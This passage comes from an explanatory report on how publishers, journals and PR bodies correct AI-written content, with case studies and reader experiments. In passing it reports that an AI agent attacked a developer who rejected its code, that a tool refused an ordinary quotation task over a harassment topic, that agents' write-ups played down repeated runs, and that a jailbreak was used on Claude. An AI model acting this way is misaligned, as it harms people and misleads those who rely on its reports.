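| How fast must they act? | Promptly | As soon as possible | Promptly |
| How prominent is the notice? | "Due prominence", which a regulator can define | On the article, with a link to a free notice | No fixed rule |
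| What must it contain? | The error and the correct position | What changed and why | No fixed rule |
| Does the old version stay visible? | Not necessarily | Usually, with a mark on it | Not necessarily |
| Who enforces the rule? | A regulator, against publishers under contract | Mostly the journals themselves | Professional bodies, against their own members |

### A press code with a regulator behind it

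The Editors' Code of Practice (2026) binds newspapers and magazines that have signed a contract with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). Clause 1 requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information, to correct a significant inaccuracy "promptly and with due prominence", and to apologize where appropriate. Editors and publishers are responsible even for material from outside contributors. IPSO makes no exception for AI. Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that responsibility for published content "always rests with the publisher", whatever tools its staff used.

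The right place for an online correction depends on what the publisher has done with the faulty article. IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media* sets out the usual positions:

- If the publisher has amended the text, a footnote may be enough.
- If the faulty text is still there, the correction may have to go directly under the headline.
- If the publisher has deleted the article, it will usually need to publish a separate correction.
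- If the error was in the headline, which more people see, the publisher may need a separate correction as well as a note on the article.

Elsevier and Amazon probably would not have met the rule on deletion, because they removed their faulty AI-written accounts without publishing a correction. IPSO also generally expects an error on social media to be corrected on the same platform. If the battery laboratory had repeated "12% longer" in a newsletter, a note on its website would not reach many of the people who had read the claim.

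A correction that meets these standards can be short. In one IPSO case, a headline misled readers about a "£73 charge" connected with cruise control. The publisher explained that £73 was the cost of filling a tank with petrol and that drivers using cruise control could save up to that amount. It added, "There is no '£73 charge'." It put the correction at the top of the article and on its corrections page, and linked to it from the homepage for 24 hours.

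An apology can fail if it leaves readers unsure what was false. In May 2025 The Telegraph published an online article about a couple who earned £345,000 a year but could no longer take five holidays because of school fees. The newspaper deleted the article after seven hours and apologized 24 days after publication. It admitted that the family photographs were stock pictures and that it could not verify the details, but denied that AI had created the story.

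In IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), the regulator's complaints committee found that The Telegraph had shown no evidence of adequate checks before publication. It also found the newspaper's apology inadequate because the apology did not explain how the rest of the article was inaccurate. The committee accepted that the newspaper could not list every error, but blamed this on the newspaper's earlier failure to take care. The Telegraph had to publish the ruling and link to it from the top half of its homepage for 24 hours.

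An organization that publishes an AI account without reviewing it may not know which sentences are true. In that case, it can't write a proper correction until it has done the checking it skipped.

IPSO published its ruling more than nine months after the article appeared, and such rulings are rare. Carbon Commentary's *Climate misinformation and press regulation*, by a critic who had himself complained to IPSO, counts just over 6,500 complaints in 2025. By his count, IPSO took up about 220 complaints in the year to July 2026, of which some 120 ended in a correction and only four in a compulsory public statement. The number of complaints overstates the number of errors, since several people may complain about one article, as they did about the Telegraph's. But judging by these figures, most corrections under the code will depend on the publisher's willingness to make them.

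American newspapers have no equivalent regulator. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) has a well-known ethics code, but nobody can enforce it, as Noveck (2026) notes in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*. In the 2014 version, SPJ told journalists to "acknowledge mistakes and correct them promptly and prominently". In autumn 2026, members approved a revision that addresses AI, with 93% in favour, according to Editor and Publisher's *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics*.

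### Politico's tools "outside the newsroom"

Newsrooms also write their own AI policies. The *AI Policy* (2026) that The Austin Chronicle, a Texas newspaper, adopted by September commits its editorial staff not to use generative AI to write stories, headlines, social media posts or newsletters. The *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) from Poynter, a journalism institute, is more permissive. It allows some AI text, such as chatbot answers, to appear before anyone has reviewed it, provided that editorial staff monitor the tool regularly. Under both policies, journalists remain responsible for everything they publish.

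A dispute at Politico, an American political news company, was about whether such standards covered AI products that its journalists had not made. During the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, Politico put AI-written "Live Summaries" on its homepage. It later offered paying subscribers a tool called Report-Builder, which used Politico's archive to write policy reports of about 500 words. The reports cited the journalists' articles, so they were AI accounts of the company's work.

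The journalists' union argued that Politico had broken their contract. The contract required management to give 60 days' notice of AI tools that would materially affect the journalists' jobs, and to negotiate over them. It also required AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

Politico's management argued that Report-Builder was not journalism. MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz as saying, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article." *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) reports that Schatz admitted at the hearing that some of the tool's output did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial workers did not review its reports.

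This defence is partly circular. The union complained that nobody had reviewed the reports, and management gave the lack of editorial review as a reason editorial standards did not apply. Subscribers would also have had little reason to care which department built the tool, since the reports carried Politico's name and cited its journalists.

The arbitrator, whom the contract empowered to settle disputes, ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that he found Politico had published the summaries without human editing and left their factual errors uncorrected. The reports contained "glaring errors" that newsroom standards would not have allowed. He wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet match human output for accuracy and accountability, a qualification that leaves room for other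 uses of AI.

Politico's management did not dispute the ruling, though the union has an interest in presenting it as a sweeping victory. Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*, quotes Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief as saying they respected the decision. Politico later agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

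The journalists won because they had a contract. A reader misled by a summary could not have brought the case, and the union mentions no corrections for such readers in its account of the settlement.

### How Ars Technica owned an error

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer. He had rejected code from an apparent AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The article included several quotations, attributed to Shambaugh's blog, that he had never written. He pointed this out, and the site took the article down. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that for a time the link led only to an error page.

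On 15 February the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a signed note. He wrote that the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", called this a serious failure and apologized to readers and to Shambaugh. This was much more specific than Bloomberg's notice about an unspecified "inaccuracy", so readers who remembered a quotation from Shambaugh now knew not to trust it.

According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, said he was working from bed with a fever when he tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from the blog. The tool refused because the post discussed harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, mistook it for Shambaugh's words and did not check it against the blog. Edwards accepted "full responsibility" and said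 his co-author was not responsible.

The Ars Technica reporter had lost his job by the end of February, Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. The site announced that it had completed a review and promised readers a guide to its use of AI.

There was reason to blame Edwards, because he had the blog post and could have checked the quotations against it in minutes. But his account also raises the question of whether anyone else was supposed to check them, since a second check is most useful when the first person is ill and in a hurry. Fisher explained that the quotations broke the site's policy but said little about who applied that policy to this article.

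### Corrections, retractions and withdrawals in science

Scientific journals publish a correction when an error leaves a paper's main finding intact, and should retract the paper when an error makes that finding unreliable. Suppose the battery laboratory's chemist published the coating results in a journal. If a table gave 30 test cells instead of 40, the journal would publish a correction. If she later found that the thermometer had been broken, so that nobody knew the temperature of any test, the journal should retract the paper.

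When a correction changes a number, the notice should generally give both the old value and the new one, according to EditFast's *Corrections, retractions, and expressions of concern*. Readers who used the paper can then work out whether the error affects them. The original article normally stays in place with a visible banner and a permanent link to the notice. The publishing platform Scholastica attributes this practice to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises journals and publishers. Editors call an unmarked change to a published paper a stealth correction, and object to it because readers can no longer tell whether they are reading the version that others cited.

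A retracted paper usually stays online too, clearly marked. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* describes the changes COPE made to its retraction advice in August 2025. COPE advises editors to publish a free-to-read retraction notice as soon as possible once they are convinced a paper is seriously flawed, even if the authors do not cooperate. It set no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many unreliable papers, considers this too vague because a notice can take many months. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained that some notices state only that the paper has been retracted.

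If an investigation will take several months, COPE recommends an expression of concern, which is a notice to readers that there is a credible problem, published before the editor knows how serious it is. A similar notice would have suited Elsevier and Amazon, which could have said they were checking a specific claim instead of leaving the text unmarked for weeks.

COPE also lists undisclosed use of AI as a form of misrepresentation that can justify retraction. An accurate paper could therefore still be retracted if its authors did not disclose the AI's role.

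A preprint is a manuscript that its authors share before peer review. They can withdraw it if they find a serious error, as OpenAI did with three manuscripts in October. No journal has endorsed the work, so a journal has nothing to retract. Large preprint servers usually mark the latest version as withdrawn and keep earlier versions available, so people who cited the manuscript can still see what it claimed.

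These norms protect papers better than they protect publishers' descriptions of papers. If Madison Williams-Hoffman had written "three" instead of "51" measurements in her own article, the journal would have been expected to publish a correction and attach it permanently to the article. Elsevier could delete the Q&A that contained this error without leaving any record of it, because the Q&A was not part of the article.

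### Why an AI system cannot be an author

In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) both said that an AI system cannot be an author. Under ICMJE's criteria, an author must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, including investigating doubts about its accuracy. A language model can't make that commitment, because if a reader questions a figure six months later, the model will have no memory of the work, cannot repeat the experiment and has no reputation or job to lose. The people who submit the paper must therefore take responsibility for any AI-written text and disclose how they used the AI.

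In January, ICMJE (2026) expanded its advice by adding a section on AI in publishing. The section covers editors and reviewers as well as authors, according to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026).

Leaving out an AI system that wrote every sentence arguably gives a false picture of who did the work, but disclosure can correct that without making the system an author. A byline also has to show readers whom to hold to account. If the battery post had carried the byline "Written by our AI assistant", readers would have known how it was written but not whom to ask about the 45 °C result. "Drafted by an AI system; checked and approved by", followed by the lead chemist's name, would provide both pieces of information, provided that she had really checked the post.

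### What public relations codes require

The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) tells its members to be honest and accurate, and to promptly correct erroneous communications for which they are responsible. This written duty is close to the one British newspapers have. In guidance on AI first issued in 2023, PRSA applies the same principles to AI text and advises members to check it. But PRSA stopped routinely enforcing its code when it adopted the present version in 2000. Its board can still expel a member whom a court or government agency has punished for conduct that breaks the code.

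Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR) keeps more of a disciplinary role. It can hear complaints and expel people, and it lists practitioners on a public register. It has over 11,000 members and, under its code, expects them to check that information is accurate before distributing it. It has published guidance on the ethics of AI since 2020. After the Telegraph ruling, it joined a journalists' institute in declaring that accuracy "is not optional" (CIPR, *Professional bodies join forces to call for renewed commitment to accuracy*, 2026).

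Neither body can order a company to publish a correction. They can act only against individual members, and the battery laboratory's communications officer doesn't have to join either.

International bodies take a similar position on responsibility. RPC's *International Chamber of Commerce publishes guidance on 'responsible AI in marketing'* (2026) summarizes advice from June that marketers remain responsible for making AI-generated campaigns honest and truthful. The International Public Relations Association goes further in its *AI Guidelines*, warning that AI output "inherently contains misinformation and bias". That claim is too strong, since AI text can be entirely accurate, but a practitioner who believed it would have good reason to check each draft.

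Newswires have the most developed correction procedure in public relations. For example, a PR Newswire correction from the software company Markup AI (2026) is titled "CORRECTION", with spaces between the letters, followed by the company's name. The notice first identifies the faulty release by its headline, date (23 June 2026) and issuer. In PR Newswire's standard form, the company then states which words should read differently, and the full corrected release follows. The release promoted a product for "the AI Era", which is not evidence that AI caused the error.

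Unlike a quiet change to a website, this format gives newsrooms that receive the service a new, clearly marked item, with a headline that lets them match it to the release they may already have used. But the corrected release appears at the original web address, so later readers may learn the old wording only if the notice quotes it. The distributor also relies on the company to report the error, so the newswire would not correct "12% longer" unless the battery laboratory admitted it was wrong.

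### One error, three notices

Suppose the laboratory published its post on 1 June and discovered the error a week later. It could respond in three ways.

In a silent edit, the laboratory replaces the opening sentence with "In small cells at 25 °C, our coating reduced capacity loss by 12%; at 45 °C it made no difference." It adds no notice.

**General disclaimer.** The laboratory leaves the sentence alone and adds "We created this post with AI, and it may contain inaccuracies."

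In a full correction, the laboratory changes the sentence and adds this under the headline: "Correction, 8 June: Until today, this post said that our coating makes batteries last 12% longer. We have not measured battery life. In 40 small cells at 25 °C, the coating reduced capacity loss by 12% over 300 cycles; at 45 °C it made no difference. An AI system drafted the post, and we did not compare it with our technical report before publishing. We have also corrected our newsletter and press release."

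| What can a reader learn? | Silent edit | General disclaimer | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right result | Yes | No | Yes |
| That the post was wrong | No | Only that it might be | Yes |
| Which claim was wrong | No | No | Yes |
| Whether they read the faulty version | No | No | Yes, from the date |
| How the error happened | No | Only that AI was involved | Yes |

For someone who first visits on 9 June, the silent edit is better than the disclaimer, because the page is now accurate. It is worse for a journalist who quoted "12% longer" on 3 June, because it removes the sentence she quoted, which the disclaimer leaves in place. If a reader challenges her and she returns to the page, she won't find the sentence and may conclude that she misquoted it.

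A correction also needs to cover the web address. If the address contains "batteries-last-12-percent-longer", the claim will still appear wherever people share the link. IPSO's predecessor, the Press Complaints Commission, advised editors to change an address that contained disputed words and to make significant changes to an article clear to readers, according to *PCC issues new guidance on online corrections*. Editors can fix a misplaced comma without telling readers, because nobody will have relied on it.

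### Did company blogs ever promise this?

A company could object that it never agreed to newspaper standards. Readers know that a corporate blog exists to promote the company, and they don't expect it to give critics a right of reply or publish a regulator's rulings on its homepage. The Editors' Code binds newspapers because they signed a contract, and Politico lost because it had made promises to its staff, but the battery laboratory has done neither.

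This is a good argument against adopting the whole press code, but a weaker one against correcting false claims, because PRSA expects corrections from people who write corporate publicity and journals expect them from scientists. Readers may allow for the laboratory's enthusiasm about its own coating, but they can't adjust for a wrong figure without knowing what is wrong with it.

Corrections also take little work. The Editors' Code requires them only for significant inaccuracies, and a laboratory with a few hundred readers could meet the main purpose of the rule with a dated paragraph under the headline. A company's lawyers may worry that customers would use the paragraph against the company in court. That could justify taking a day or two over the wording, but leaving "12% longer" on the page would expose the company to further claims from people who read the figure in the meantime.

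## Do disclaimers and corrections change what readers believe?

Corrections change what readers believe, but they seldom undo the effect of a false claim completely. AI labels change beliefs little or not at all, and often lower trust in whoever published the text. Less is known about general accuracy disclaimers, but results for similar warnings are discouraging.

### AI labels and belief

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It ran in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's labelling rule took effect. The three groups differed only in the notice they saw. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. The third saw the same label together with the chatbot's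 instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim of persuading.

| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Participants noticed the label, since 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But they learned little from it, because at least 98% of each group knew they were talking to an AI system.

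Readers of a press release are usually less sure who wrote it, so a label might matter more. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, using written messages about public policy. They told some of their 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Only 31% of the people without a label guessed that AI was the author.

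The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect, ratings of accuracy or willingness to share. The estimated difference between an AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so a small effect in either direction remains possible. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages and called the AI an "expert", which may have weakened the label's effect.

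Other experiments found a small drop in perceived accuracy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. Half saw a sentence at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated the article's accuracy lower than the others did, by 4.1% of the scale, but supported the policy just as much. The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may shrink as the technology becomes familiar.

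In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings of headlines by 2.66 percentage points whether the headlines were true or false, so it did not help readers tell them apart. A "false" label on false headlines lowered ratings by 9.33 points.

Labels may also make unlabelled material more convincing. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. If the same happens with text, readers could trust an unlabelled press release too much when nobody has checked it.

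### AI labels and trust in the publisher

A label can reduce goodwill toward the publisher without changing how persuasive a claim is. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use. Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%, and students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%.

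Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason in a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked people about a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Those who objected called this unusual, insincere or "taking the easy route". A second experiment supported the idea that such impressions lower trust. A reader can make these judgements about a person's effort and sincerity without doubting any fact in the text.

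That may explain why a study of research summaries, the closest match to many AI accounts, found no such penalty. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers who knew machine learning to rate scientific abstracts on a scale from −2 to 2. Average trust in fully AI-written abstracts was 0.54 when readers knew who had written them and 0.51 when they did not. For human-written abstracts, it was 0.78 with disclosure and 0.38 without. The sample was small, so these differences are uncertain. When readers had to guess who had written the abstracts, they correctly identified only 3 of 33 fully AI-written ones.

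The amount of detail in a disclosure can also affect trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version lowered trust, even though it said that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version.

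Both kinds of disclosure made readers more likely to check an article's source, which could help expose an error in an AI account. But participants only had to spend a token to see the name of the source and its headline. Opening a technical report and finding the 45 °C result on page 31 takes much more effort.

A byline such as "Drafted by an AI system; checked and approved by" the lead chemist might protect belief in the chemist's results but not the laboratory's reputation for effort. Altay and Gilardi found that people doubted labelled headlines because they assumed AI had done everything, including choosing the topic. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label no longer lowered ratings. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people said a human had reviewed the AI's work.

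This gives publishers a reason not to disclose their use of AI, but Ober reports that trust fell furthest when someone else revealed it. An organization that adds an AI label only after outsiders have found its errors may therefore lose more trust than one that discloses from the start, although the experiments did not test late labels.

### Why a general warning is weaker than a fact-check

A warning can change what people think of a source without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, changed how people saw the chatbot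 but not its influence on them.

The stronger warning lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary between people), a small effect. But participants remained about as sure they had been in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that "may make mistakes" notices could have the same weakness, but they did not test one. A reader of the battery post could likewise trust the laboratory's blog less and still believe its claim of "12% longer".

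A general disclaimer can also do little for accuracy, because it doesn't identify which claims are wrong. Suppose a post makes 20 factual claims, one of them false, and a reader is 95% confident in each. If "This post may contain mistakes" lowers that confidence to 90%, the reader's beliefs become slightly more accurate about the false claim but slightly less accurate about the 19 true ones. A correction could reduce confidence in the false claim to nearly zero without affecting the others. Some readers might take the correction as a sign of carelessness and doubt the whole post, but they would still know which claim was false.

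The chatbot experiment with three notices fits this explanation. The notice that halved the chatbot's influence stated which position the chatbot would push and how, so people knew what to resist.

### Corrections and the continued influence effect

Psychologists often study corrections using a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read a series of short reports. An early report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one says there were none. When asked afterwards what could have caused the explosions, many people still mention the liquids. This is the continued influence effect, in which a retracted claim continues to affect people's reasoning. It can occur even when people remember the correction and have been warned about the effect, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

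Estimates of how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected differ widely. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 results from 6,878 participants. Corrections shifted beliefs by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, a large effect. But people who had read a false claim and then its correction still differed from people who had never seen the claim by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), who combined 32 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, found a much smaller remaining influence, a correlation of −0.05. Neither figure can simply be applied to company blogs, but in both analyses corrections reduced the false claim's influence without removing it entirely.

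One explanation is that people want a complete account of what happened. If a correction removes the cause of the fire without offering another, they may prefer the old story to a gap. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025) therefore recommends that a correction replace the false explanation with another. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), likewise concludes that corrections work best when they include a detailed reason. However, Chan and colleagues found that detailed corrections were also associated with more lingering influence from the misinformation.

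The correction to the battery post should deny "12% longer" and say what the laboratory measured, because a denial alone would leave readers wondering where the 12% came from.

Flattering errors may be easier to undo than harmful ones. In an experiment reported in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* (2021), corrections cancelled the persuasive effect of positive misinformation, but some effect of negative misinformation persisted. The corrections worked equally well on both, but the negative claims had influenced people more to begin with. This is one result from a different subject, but if it holds for accounts of research, a correction would do more for the laboratory's readers than for Madison Williams-Hoffman, whose study Elsevier's Q&A had made look worthless.

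### Is it too late once people have read the text?

A notice can still work when readers see it after the claim. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 2,683 people true and false headlines from social media. "True" and "false" tags appeared before, during or after each headline, and a control group saw none. A week later everyone rated the headlines again. Compared with the control group, people made 25.3% fewer mistakes if the tags had come after the headlines, 8.6% fewer if they had come with them and 5.7% fewer if they had come before. Perhaps people remember a verdict better when they have already formed an opinion that it confirms or contradicts.

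This is the best evidence that some notices an organization adds after publication may work. EU law requires an AI label no later than when a reader first sees the text, but a fact-check may work best just after the reader has seen it.

However, the result gives little support for disclaimers added after publication. In the experiment, the tag appeared immediately after each headline, everyone in the group saw it, and it included a verdict on a particular claim. A general disclaimer added a week later has none of these advantages. A dated correction also misses many of the first readers, but it does include a verdict on a particular claim.

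The effect of even a specific correction fades over time. In an experiment with about 600 people, published as *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023), corrections accounted for 49% of the variation in how far people relied on false claims when researchers asked them immediately, but only 7% after a delay. These figures are partial eta squared, which leaves out variation due to the other factors in the experiment. Repeating a correction, as the Listerine order required, might slow the fading.

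### Who sees the correction?

In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants saw the correction, which a company can't do with its readers. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (2020) notes that fact-checks tend to spread more slowly on social media than misinformation does. There seems to be no good measurement of how many of the original readers of a company's page later see a correction.

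Suppose 1,000 people believed the mistaken "12% longer" claim, 100 of them return to the page, and the correction convinces 80. Perfect wording would convince only 20 more. If 600 of the original readers also receive the laboratory's newsletter and half of them open a corrected issue, the existing wording could convince about 240. A company that wants to undo an error should therefore spend more effort on distributing the correction than on polishing it.

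AI systems can also keep an error in circulation. For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues collected 217 prominent papers that journals had retracted or corrected, or about which others had raised concerns. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to rate each paper 30 times from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received an average score between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

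The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. One claim concerned the earliest known species of cheetah. It came from a paper that had named the species from a forged fossil, which the journal retracted in 2012.

For two further papers in the study, the researchers mistakenly submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and the average scores fell to 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4. A notice contains little research to rate, so the low scores alone don't prove anything. But they are consistent with the idea that the system could react to a notice in the text it received and failed to connect a paper with a notice published elsewhere. A company would be wise to put its correction in ordinary text next to the claim.

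AI tools that search current sources can handle retractions better if someone supplies data on them. In MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), reporters asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. The tool Consensus cited 18 of them without noting the retractions. After its makers added retraction data, it cited five. Corrections to company blogs do not appear in retraction databases, so an AI system would have to find the laboratory's notice on the page, which would be impossible if the laboratory had silently deleted the post.

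These tests used systems from 2024 and 2025, and ChatGPT 4o-mini worked without a web search. Current systems may well handle retractions better.

### Can a disclaimer make the publisher careless?

In the classic experiment on this question, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Advisers who were paid more when the students' estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the estimates were high suggested about $20, and about $24 when the students were told of this conflict of interest.

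The students discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have inflated their figures because they expected a discount, or because they felt that people who had been warned could look after themselves.

A communications office could reason in the second way. If every post carries the notice "may contain mistakes", staff may start to think they don't need to compare drafts with the technical report. The parallel is loose, because the advisers disclosed a financial interest and knew they were exaggerating, whereas an officer who skips the check doesn't know what the draft got wrong. An AI label could even make staff more careful, if they expect critics to look harder at the text. The experiment applies best to an organization that adopts a standing disclaimer and then decides it can do without review. It can't explain an error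 in a post published without a disclaimer, although adding a notice later might affect how carefully staff prepare the next one.

### What the experiments support for each notice

| Notice | Belief in the false claim | Trust in the publisher | Largest gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Little or no change | Often falls | Labels added days after publication |
| Accuracy disclaimer | Probably little change, judging by chatbot warnings | Probably falls slightly | "May contain errors" on a published text |
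| Correction | Falls, seldom to zero, and the effect fades | Unclear | How many original readers see it |

None of these experiments tested a company's AI-written account of its own work, and no such test appears to exist. The closest experiments used scientific abstracts, news articles and policy messages. Gallegos and colleagues caution that their messages, which named no institution, are a poor guide to institutional communication. A company's name could raise or lower readers' trust. They might believe the battery laboratory because it ran the tests, or discount everything it publishes because it sells the coating.

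The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could show people the faulty battery post and, a few days later, send each person an AI label, a general disclaimer, a correction or nothing. After another week, they could ask everyone what the coating does.

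## When can unedited AI text be published responsibly, and what checking does it need?

An organization can responsibly publish unedited AI text in two cases. It can show the text as a sample of what a model wrote, without vouching for the claims in it. Or it can publish the text as its own account, after someone who knows the work has checked every factual claim and found nothing to change.

### Reasons to leave the text alone

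The best argument against editing is that it removes a model's mistakes, which people need to see to judge how reliable the model is. If Epoch AI had corrected its agents' write-ups without saying so, outsiders could not have learned that the agents played down their repeated runs. Editing also makes it unclear who wrote what. If a press officer rewrites half the sentences in a draft, readers can't use it to judge either the officer or the model.

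*A Conversation on Consciousness with Anthropic's Claude* (Shanahan, 2024) reproduces in full a conversation of some 43,000 words with Claude 3 Opus. Shanahan kept his typing errors in case they had affected the replies. He also told readers that he had opened with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its usual restrictions, so that Claude would discuss its own "consciousness". A tidier version would have been easier to read but less useful to other researchers.

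An organization with 200 technical reports and one press officer may never have time to summarize most of them. If it published AI summaries of all 200 and 190 had no serious error, many readers would be better off than with no summaries.

The argument from evidence is a reason not to edit a draft, but a laboratory can still check it, leave the text unchanged, and print notes beside any false statements. Only the argument from speed counts against checking, and its strength depends on how many errors get through and whom they harm.

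### Specimen or assertion?

An organization that publishes AI text as a sample of a model's output vouches only that a particular model produced it under particular conditions, but if it publishes the text as an assertion, it vouches for the content. Logicians similarly distinguish between mentioning a sentence and using it.

The same AI-written sentence can be an assertion or a specimen, depending on how it is presented. If a laboratory's news page runs "Our new coating makes batteries last 12% longer" under the headline "Better batteries", the laboratory is asserting it. The laboratory can present the same sentence as a specimen by using the headline "What an AI system wrote when we asked about our coating", including the prompt, and noting that the claim about battery life is wrong.

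One test is whether a reader who found an error would blame the laboratory or the model. If she would blame the laboratory, it has published an assertion rather than a specimen of the model's output. Whom she blames depends mostly on the headline, byline and opening lines, whatever the publisher privately intended. A disclaimer in the terms of use won't change her mind, and a "Buy now" button makes the text look like an assertion because it invites her to act on it.

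A useful specimen of unedited AI text needs to disclose the model, the prompt, the date, any cuts and how many drafts the publisher generated, as well as carry an AI label. A laboratory that generates 20 drafts and publishes the best one has edited by selection, even if it hasn't changed a word. OpenAI's reasoning walkthroughs from August are also poor specimens, because they only reconstruct the model's working text.

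A journalist or a search engine can also quote "12% longer" without the headline that frames it. The framing does not guarantee legal protection either, since the Hamburg court treated Grok's posts as xAI's own statements although users could see that a chatbot had written them. A laboratory that publishes a specimen of AI writing about its own product should therefore mark any claim it knows to be false.

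### Anthropic's two experiments

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published model-written text under two nearly opposite sets of rules.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blog called *Claude Explains*. According to Tom's Guide's *I just read Claude’s new blog*, Claude wrote only the drafts, and subject experts and editors then added examples and context, reshaped the structure and verified the facts. Readers could reasonably have expected raw model output, because the home page described the blog as a place where "Claude is writing on every topic under the sun".

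Anthropic also adopted the blog's claims as its own. Two posts from the same day, *Simplify complex codebases with Claude* (2025), which is about tidying up software, and *Improve code maintainability using Claude* (2025), have the byline "Claude and the Anthropic Team". The first recommends two Anthropic products, invites readers to sign up and has no disclaimer, so Anthropic is plainly asserting the post's claims.

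The reviewers of that post seem to have missed some errors. The post credits Claude with having "built two tools", Claude.ai and Claude Code, although Claude.ai is the service through which people use the model. It also gives separate lists of sample prompts for the two products, but the lists are identical. These errors are minor, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the model or an editor introduced them, so they reveal little about Claude and the blog could not serve as a sample of its unedited writing.

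Futurism reports that Anthropic closed the blog after a few weeks and erased the posts without explanation. When Futurism asked why, the company called the blog a "pilot". According to *Anthropic Discontinues Blog from AI Chatbot Claude* (Mousicos, 2025), readers had complained that they couldn't tell who was writing it, and more than 24 websites had linked to its posts.

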